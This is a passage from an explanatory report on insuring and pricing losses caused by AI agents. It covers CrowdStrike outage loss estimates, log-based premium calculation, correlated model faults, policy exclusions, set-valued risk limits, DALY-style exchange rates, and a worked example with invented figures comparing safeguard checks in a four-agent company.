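Other firms also estimated losses. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, did so for the market in standalone cyber policies. Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, based its range on existing models of accidental events, according to Carrier Management (2024). *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under* (Day, 2024) reports that cyber insurer's estimate, and Cappelletti quotes one from the rating agency Fitch.

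| Firm | Insured loss | Whose losses |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $540 million–$1.08 billion | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| CyberCube | $400 million–$1.5 billion | Holders of standalone cyber policies |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million–$1 billion | Holders of cyber insurance worldwide |
| Coalition | At most $960 million | Holders of cyber insurance in the US |
| Fitch | $5–9 billion | All insured companies worldwide |

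The differences between the first three estimates must come from method rather than scope, because Parametrix counted the fewest companies but the low end of its range is the highest of the three. Parametrix took a percentage of an estimated total loss, while Guy Carpenter worked from modelled scenarios. Assumptions also matter. Even with the same scope, Coalition's figure could fall below $300 million under more favourable ones.

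Fitch's figure is several times as high as the others, perhaps partly because its scope is wider. The law firm Reed Smith points out that one outage can lead to claims under cyber, general liability and directors' policies. But scope alone may not explain the difference, and Fitch's estimate was preliminary.

CyberCube thought the outage could be the largest single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance, yet it also calculated that losses of this size should occur about once every two to six years. Market growth could explain part of the mismatch, because the same outage would have led to fewer claims when fewer companies had cyber insurance. Any remaining mismatch would mean that the industry had been lucky or that the model overestimated how often such losses occur.

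All these estimates date from the weeks after the outage. Nearly a year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reported that people in the industry called the financial impact negligible. This fits the lower estimates better than Fitch's, but it isn't a count of the claims paid. US insurers report their cyber policy losses to regulators, according to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), but these figures are totals for all cyber policies, so they don't show what insurers paid for one outage.

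### Pricing a session from its log

For AI agents, insurers don't yet have even this much to work from. Xu and colleagues propose pricing each session from the agent's log, which they call a trace. In their main example, a coding agent repairs the way a program reads dates and then updates a company's live database. The calculation has six steps:

1. Sort the agent's actions by type. Here there are ten: six reads, an edit, a test, the database update and a final check.
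2. Score each action. The score is the action's irreversibility times a weighted sum of four other factors: its blast radius, its uncertainty, its timing, and how clearly the log would link a loss to it. Reads, tests and checks have an irreversibility of zero, so they score zero. The edit scores 0.081 and the database update 0.621.
3. Combine the scores, with a weight of 60% on the average action and 40% on the worst ones. The result is 0.290.
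4. Convert this into a probability of loss, using a fixed curve. The result is 22.1%.
5. Multiply by the amount at stake. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.
6. Calculate the premium, the price of the insurance. It is 1.05 times the expected loss, plus 0.3 times the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, plus $50 for administration. The result is $12,324.

The full method also applies the terms of the policy:

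expected claim = P(loss) × strength of the evidence × (1 − customer's share) × average loss after deductible and limit

For a software company with $35,000 of assets at risk, the default deductible is $1,750 and the default limit is $28,000. The insurer would pay $27,450 on a loss of $29,200, before any reduction for weak evidence or for any share of the loss that the customer agreed to bear.

The third step has a large effect on the price. Xu and colleagues define "the worst ones" as the worst fifth of the actions, which would be two out of ten, but the example uses only the worst one. With the worst two, the probability of loss would be 13% and the expected loss about $3,780. The probability would also stay below the 15% threshold at which the system in the example intervenes before the database update.

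The irreversibility scores depend on facts that the company may not know at first, as with the PocketOS deletion. Xu and colleagues give that deletion the maximum score of 1, but on their scale a deletion scores only 0.7 if the data can be restored.

### Why the costs are scenarios

Insurers have no substantial record of claims for losses caused by agents, so Xu and colleagues based the $29,200 on costs they considered plausible for each kind of task. They checked these costs against the 31 public events, most of which were data breaches, cyberattacks and software failures that didn't involve AI agents. The assumed cost is highest for financial tasks, at an average of $501,000 per loss, but only two of the events concern finance.

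The other checks don't test the loss amounts either. Xu and colleagues compared their categories of loss with 10,037 cyber incidents, which shows that the categories are broad enough. An expert reviewed the labels on 300 sessions and accepted 295 unchanged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the labelling rules but not the size of the losses.

The same problem affects their main result. In a simulation of 25,000 sessions, charging one price for each product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700, while pricing from the log missed it by $569. But the simulation generated each log from the true probability of failure and calculated the right answer from the assumed costs, so the result shows that the method can recover what the researchers put in. The risk score was a much weaker guide on 5,000 real coding runs. Given one failed and one successful run, it would rank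 the failed one as riskier 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Even accurate prices may not keep an insurer solvent. With the premium formula from the example, premiums covered claims and costs in only 23.8% of simulated periods. Raising the weight on the worst cases from 0.3 to 1 increased this to 79.8%. But at that weight, insuring the $29,200 in the example would cost about $25,150, which few companies would pay.

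The method, like the formulas for a single agent's expected harm, leaves out the connections between agents. The ordering agent's log would show an ordinary order even if the extractor agent had misread the price it was based on.

### One fault and thousands of claims

An insurer with many customers can usually predict its average claim well, because their losses happen at different times. A fault in an AI model that they all use removes this advantage.

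Suppose claims average $1,000 per customer in a normal year, but each year has a 1% chance of a shared fault that raises the average to $50,000. The long-run average is $1,490. An insurer that charges $2,000 makes money in 99 years out of 100 and loses $48,000 per customer in the other. Gaining more customers doesn't help, because they all claim in the same year. Xu and colleagues prove that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

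*q* × (1 − *q*) × (average claim with the fault − average claim without it)²

where *q* is the probability of the shared fault. In this example, the standard deviation stays at about $4,900 per customer however many customers the insurer has. Without the shared fault, it would shrink towards zero.

With a million customers, the bad year would cost $50 billion. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could absorb losses in the low tens of billions, but that losses above about $50 billion would need government support or other sources of capital. They report that three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of the market. A single court ruling that expands liability could raise the losses of many customers at once, just as a technical fault could.

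According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently manage this risk by excluding failures of the underlying model and keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The exclusion can be hard to apply because the insurer has to establish that a loss came from the model and not from how the customer set up its agent, which is often impossible without detailed logs. Trout and colleagues consider the multiplier for correlated losses the most uncertain part of their own pricing formula.

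Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from public descriptions of insurance policies. They compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no product that covers losses caused by a shared model across many insured companies. One alternative is a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if a defined event occurs, but nobody has agreed on what that event should be. An outage of a set length is one possibility, though the length of an outage may have little to do with how much insurers have to pay.

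### Reading the exclusions

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Several have also filed their own exclusions, and regulators had approved over 80% of such forms when Trout and colleagues wrote. The broadest exclusion Leung and colleagues examined, from the insurer W. R. Berkley, excludes 39 of the 55 threats.

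The evidence is mixed on whether insurers exclude these risks because they don't think they can price them. At least eight products advertise cover for false statements by AI models, so some insurers sell what others exclude. Trout and colleagues also report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in older policies that don't mention AI, so an insurer that adds an exclusion may just be ending cover it never charged for. The evidence that insurers don't think they can price the risk is stronger for correlated losses, because Leung and colleagues found nobody selling cover for them.

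The products on sale are weak evidence that insurers have found the right price. Leung and colleagues counted what insurers advertise, which may be more than their contracts cover. None of the products has a published record of how its claims developed, and two of the main sellers, Armilla and AIUC, have offered this cover for less than two years. (Trout, the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works for AIUC.)

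Insurance cover also doesn't seem to follow the harms that people report most. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues matched the same threats to 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the study found no incidents of it. Three cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift may be underreported because it has no obvious moment of failure. Insurers can't price cover from these incident counts, because the counts don't measure how often customers claim or how much each claim costs.

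### What a partial price can decide

An insured loss measures what a policy pays, not how much harm a failure does. If the waiting period in the earlier example were 12 hours instead of eight, the payment would fall from $40,000 to $30,000, but the outage would still cost $100,000. Trout and colleagues estimate that insurers pay only 1–10% of all cyber losses in the economy. Estimates of companies' lost revenue also leave out some harm, such as the harm to callers when the CrowdStrike outage disrupted at least one emergency phone line.

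An estimate that prices only some of the harm can still be enough to justify a precaution. Xu and colleagues recommend a human review whenever it would reduce expected claims by more than it costs. Their default cost for reviewing a coding agent's work is $80. With an expected loss of $6,453, the review would pay for itself if it prevented just over 1% of that loss. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the review would only need to prevent about an eighth of the loss, and any harm left out of the estimate would strengthen the case for review.

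A check that costs $500 and prevents $300 in claims may still be worthwhile because of harms that the policy doesn't cover. Prices that leave out some harms can also rank two checks in the wrong order. A check that prevents $5,000 in wrong orders looks better than one that prevents $2,000 in claims over leaked addresses, but the second figure leaves out the harm to customers who never make a claim.

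## What can be computed without a common unit of loss

Banks hold capital to cover losses in bad years, and a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss on any loan. Nagaraj and Lee argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that nothing can serve the same purpose for AI agents, partly because the harms that agents cause have no common unit. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes the impact in a risk estimate as "usually financial". If every calculation needed a common unit, a company would have to put a price on each kind of harm before it could model its agents' failures.

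### Why capital has no counterpart

An agent might expose a customer's record, send money to the wrong account and break a compliance rule in the same session. Nagaraj and Lee think that no exchange rate between these harms is defensible, and that setting a rate "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

Safeguards for agents, such as human review, backups and narrow permissions, aren't interchangeable the way capital is. Spare reviewers, for example, can't restore a deleted database. Each safeguard also achieves less as a company adds more of it. In a simulation with invented inputs, Nagaraj and Lee measured the loss that only one session in a hundred exceeds. The first units of review capacity reduced that loss by $4,056 each, and the last units by $589 each.

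Some harm is irreversible, and certain safeguards provably can't keep it within a limit. Suppose a company's average loss in the worst 1% of sessions must not exceed $2,500. An irrevocable transfer costs at least $50,000 and, under the worst attack considered, happens in about 0.59% of sessions. Those sessions would make up about 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there would be at least 59% of $50,000, or about $29,500. Backups can't reduce this, so the company has to remove the agent's ability to make such transfers.

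The proof assumes that reviewers never stop an irrevocable transfer, but in the simulation they blocked 90% of the harmful actions they reviewed. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if review can stop some transfers. If review stopped 90% of them, the minimum would fall to about $2,970, just above the limit. At 92%, it would fall below the limit, and the proof would no longer rule out relying on review.

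Capital determines who bears a bank's losses but doesn't reverse them. It lets depositors get their money even when a loan isn't repaid. A company could likewise hold money to pay claims after a data leak, which would protect its creditors but not the people whose records leaked. Because a leak can't be reversed, there is good reason to invest in prevention, but a money buffer can still be useful.

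Even capital isn't always interchangeable between banks. In *Measures of Systemic Risk*, Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber (2015) modelled 100 financial firms in two equal groups. In some versions, one firm's profit could not offset another's loss, and once one group's capital fell below a certain level, no amount of extra capital in the other group made the system acceptable. Every figure in that model was still in money, so the clearest difference between agents and banks is that agents' losses have no common unit.

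### A limit on each kind of harm

Nagaraj and Lee replace the single buffer with a loss vector, a list of losses of different kinds, each in its own unit, which nobody adds together. Theirs contains a sum of dollars, an index of exposed data and an index of compliance breaches. The company sets a limit for each entry. The measure of risk is then a set and not a number:

risk = the set of safeguard combinations that keep every remaining loss within its limit

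The riskier the agent, the fewer combinations of controls keep it within all the limits. In their simulation, Nagaraj and Lee varied review capacity and reversibility, each on a scale from 0 to 3. One limit allowed a financial loss above $2,500 in at most one session in a hundred. Another allowed a large irrevocable transfer in at most one session in a thousand. About 53% of the combinations met all the limits, and 38% did so against a stronger attacker. When review capacity was below about 1, no amount of reversibility was enough to meet them all.

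The result can depend on which statistic the limit applies to. When Nagaraj and Lee applied the same $2,500 limit to the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, no combination of the two safeguards met it. The limit on transfers is also looser than it may seem, because a company with a million sessions a year could have 1,000 large irrevocable transfers and still comply.

Set-valued risk measures were first used in finance, for markets where investors hold several assets that they can't freely exchange. *Geometrically convex return risk measures on AM-algebras* (2026) traces them to work by Jouini and colleagues in 2004. Feinstein and colleagues define the systemic risk of a group of banks as the set of extra capital allocations that would make the outcome acceptable to a regulator. They find the edge of this set by testing points on a grid, which takes much longer as the number of separate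 groups grows. *Systemic values-at-risk and their sample-average approximations* (2024) describes other methods, including one for Rogers and Veraart's model of clearing with bankruptcy costs.

Some AI laws also set separate limits for casualties and damage. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as those that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A legislature can pass such a rule without deciding what a life is worth in dollars. But separate limits ignore combinations of harm. An event that killed 45 people and caused $900 million in damage would fall below both limits, while one that caused $1.1 billion in damage and hurt nobody would exceed one of them.

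### Exchange rates in health statistics

Health researchers have combined unlike harms in one unit for decades. One disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one lost year of healthy life. Researchers calculate the burden of a disease by multiplying the years lived with it by a disability weight, then adding the years of life lost to early death. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. If someone lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies five years early, the burden is 2 + 5 = 7 DALYs.

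Such a unit is useful in practice because health budgets have to cover many diseases. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of comparing hepatitis treatment with a measles vaccination programme. Counting cases of liver failure and measles would not show which achieves more for the same money.

The weights now come from surveys of the public. Respondents read descriptions of two hypothetical people and choose the healthier one. If nearly everyone chooses the same person, the two conditions get very different weights. The 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study used household surveys in five countries and an open web survey. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) added responses from four European countries.

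*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* applies the method to 37,318 people in Japan. The weights ranged from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck, so one year with the injury counts as much as about 177 years with mild anaemia. Taking opposite ends of the two weights' uncertainty intervals gives a range from about 60 to over 800 years.

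Multi-attribute utility theory offers a more formal defence. It identifies the conditions under which a single formula can represent someone's preferences between outcomes that differ in several ways. Turner and colleagues describe a proof of this kind for the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a related measure that multiplies the years someone lives by the quality of their health. The main conditions are:

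- The value of a state of health doesn't depend on how long it lasts.
- People would give up the same share of their remaining life for a given improvement in health, however long they have left.
- People are indifferent between a certain number of years and a gamble with the same average.

Researchers can test these conditions. The evidence is against the last one, since studies of gambles over survival consistently find that people are not indifferent. DALYs have no equivalent proof.

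A company could test an exchange rate for its agents' failures in a similar way. If it counts every misleading report as a fixed number of dollars, it assumes that the tenth in a month does as much harm as the first. No single rate is right if managers stop trusting the reports after the third misleading one.

### Whose judgement sets the rate

Critics reply that exchange rates are value judgements, and the history of the DALY partly supports this view. Small panels of experts set the first weights. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* calls their choices arbitrary and notes that several later injury weights were criticised as illogical. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* adds that the panel members came mostly from high-income countries, although some of the conditions they judged overwhelmingly affect people in poorer ones.

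The early studies also weighted each year of life by the person's age and gave future years less weight than present ones. *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years* records the objection that the age weights had no empirical basis and did not reflect what societies value. The Global Burden of Disease study has since dropped both adjustments, which changed the measured burden even though no one's health had changed.

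Surveys have made the weights less dependent on a few experts, but they haven't produced a single agreed set. Of the 226 Japanese weights with a global equivalent, 55 differed from it by more than a factor of two. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* reports that a household survey in Cape Town, *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, also produced weights that differed significantly from the global ones. But the Japanese and global weights were highly correlated, so people in different places seem to agree more on which conditions are worse than on how much worse they are.

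The same dispute has come up in AI regulation. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) reports that the European Commission considered it impossible to quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts sometimes do put an amount of money on such effects. In one case, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to another country.

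Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead. A ranking is easier to agree on, but ranked harms can't be added up. If a company ranks a leaked address below a misleading report, it still doesn't know whether three leaked addresses are worse than one misleading report. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, averages severity ratings on a five-point scale. This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which already assumes something about how many lesser harms equal a greater one.

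Researchers can calculate some things from ranked data without putting a price on each harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei extended the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to data on AI incidents in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). They found that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated. Their index can help set priorities, but it can't be used to work out how many incidents of one kind would be as bad as one incident of another.

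Setting separate limits also requires value judgements, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. They suggest that the finance, privacy and compliance departments each set their own limit, and that a senior committee decide on any trade-offs between them.

Their results also show that limits imply exchange rates. In a simpler model with a third safeguard, prevention, they calculated the cheapest combination that met every limit. Relaxing the data limit would have saved 0.48 units of safeguard cost per point, and relaxing the compliance limit would have saved 0.30. A company with these limits is therefore paying 1.6 times as much to avoid the last point of data exposure as to avoid the last point of compliance breaches. For each of the two harms, the formula is

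saving per unit of extra limit = unit cost of the safeguard ÷ (strength of the safeguard × limit)

Only the limit in this formula can reflect how bad the harm is. Cheaper backups would change the implied exchange rate even if nobody had changed their mind about data leaks. A company could calculate the rates its limits imply, and revise the limits if nobody will defend those rates.

Outsiders can challenge a published exchange rate, as they did with the age weights. Publishing the rate also makes manipulation easier to detect. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that assess their own systems choose the method that puts them in a lower risk category. A company could do this by choosing a convenient exchange rate or limit.

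### Where a common unit is needed

A model of how failures spread can run even if the dispute over how to value losses is unresolved. It needs a state variable for each kind of failure and a rule for how one agent's state affects the next agent's, such as a transmission coefficient. When an agent halts, the variable is each other agent's remaining output. For a false claim, it is whether an agent holds the claim, and for a misread price, it is the size of the error.

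The error reproduction number, for example, is a count of agents and involves no prices. The Economic Systemic Risk Index uses sales to add up the lost output, but only after the model has calculated how much each firm can still produce.

A common unit is necessary when different losses draw on one buffer, and it should be the unit that measures the buffer. A bad loan and a legal fine both reduce a bank's equity, so a model has to express both in money to determine whether the bank fails. For agents, the buffer could be staff time. Suppose employees have eight hours a day for repairs, and it takes two hours to fix a wrong order and one hour to correct a report. Three of each would take nine hours, so some errors would remain overnight and might spread further. Even a model that only tracks how errors spread would therefore have to express both kinds of error in repair hours.

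Comparing totals may also require a common unit of loss. If wrong orders fall from ten a month to six while misleading reports rise from two to five, the company can't tell whether things have improved without deciding how bad a wrong order is compared with a misleading report. If both numbers fall, the company can tell that things have improved without making that comparison.

In the remaining case, safeguards compete for one budget. A company that can afford only one of two checks may have to decide which harm matters more.

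### Two checks in the four-agent company

Every number in this example is invented. The extractor agent makes 2 errors a day. The pricing agent adopts 60% of them, and the ordering agent adopts 50% of the pricing agent's errors. The reporting agent adopts 30% of the extractor's errors. For simplicity, the other agents make no errors of their own.

| Agent | Calculation | Wrong outputs per day (invented) |
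|---|---|---|
| Extractor | – | 2.0 |
| Pricing | 2 × 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Ordering | 1.2 × 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Reporting | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 4.4 |

This calculation of spread uses no prices. The total of 4.4 could help the company estimate how many outputs its staff will have to correct, but it doesn't measure damage.

Suppose a wrong order costs $5,000 and recoverability is 0.4, so 60% of the damage remains. The loss from wrong orders is 0.6 × 60% × $5,000, or $1,800 a day. Managers act on the reports immediately, so the company can't undo any of the misleading ones. Its daily loss vector is $1,800 and 0.6 misleading reports.

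The company can afford one check. If it halves the share of errors that the pricing agent adopts, wrong orders also fall by half, which saves $900 a day. If it halves the share that the reporting agent adopts, it avoids 0.3 misleading reports a day. When both checks cost the same, the one at the reporting agent is better only if a misleading report costs more than

$900 ÷ 0.3 = $3,000

So the company only needs to know whether the price of a misleading report is above or below $3,000. It could ask its managers whether they would rather avoid one misleading report or a loss of $3,000, much as the health surveys ask people to compare two conditions.

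Some choices don't require putting a price on a misleading report. A check that halves the extractor's own errors would save $900 and avoid 0.3 misleading reports. If all three checks cost the same, this one is better than either of the others at any such price.

The next table varies the number of extractor errors and the recoverability of wrong orders. These figures are invented too.

| Extractor errors per day | Recoverability | Wrong outputs per day | Saving from the pricing check | Reports avoided by the reporting check | Break-even price of a report |
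|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.4 | $900 | 0.3 | $3,000 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 8.8 | $1,800 | 0.6 | $3,000 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.4 | $300 | 0.3 | $1,000 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8.8 | $600 | 0.6 | $1,000 |

Doubling the extractor's errors doubles the benefit of both checks and leaves the break-even price the same. The company can therefore choose between two equally expensive checks without knowing how often the extractor fails, but it needs that rate to decide whether either is worth buying.

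Recoverability does not affect the spread, but it can change whether the pricing check or the reporting check is better. If a misleading report costs $2,000, the pricing check is better when recoverability is 0.4, and the reporting check is better when it is 0.8. The pricing check is better in all four rows if a misleading report costs less than $1,000, and the reporting check is better in all four if it costs more than $3,000. The check at the extractor remains better than both in every row.

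The break-even price also depends on what the loss vector leaves out. The example assumes that a wrong price does damage only if it leads to a wrong order. If each wrong price also cost the company $500 in sales it could not recover, the pricing check would save another $300 a day in the original case, and the break-even price would rise to $4,000.

The company could instead follow Nagaraj and Lee and set a limit for each harm, say $1,000 a day for wrong orders and 0.4 misleading reports a day. With a larger budget, it could combine the three checks:

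| Checks in place | Loss from wrong orders per day (invented) | Misleading reports per day (invented) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800 | 0.6 | No |
| Pricing | $900 | 0.6 | No |
| Reporting | $1,800 | 0.3 | No |
| Pricing and reporting | $900 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Extractor | $900 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Extractor and pricing | $450 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Extractor and reporting | $900 | 0.15 | Yes |
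| All three | $450 | 0.15 | Yes |

The last five rows are the acceptable combinations. The extractor check alone and the pricing and reporting checks together are the only two that become unacceptable if any check is removed. Both leave the same losses, so the company can buy the cheaper one.

Suppose the pricing check costs $300 a day, the reporting check $400 and the extractor check $800. The company would buy the first two for $700. It needs the reporting check only to meet the limit on misleading reports, so it would pay $400 a day to avoid 0.3 misleading reports, or about $1,333 per report. If its managers would rather accept a misleading report than pay that much, the limit of 0.4 is too strict.
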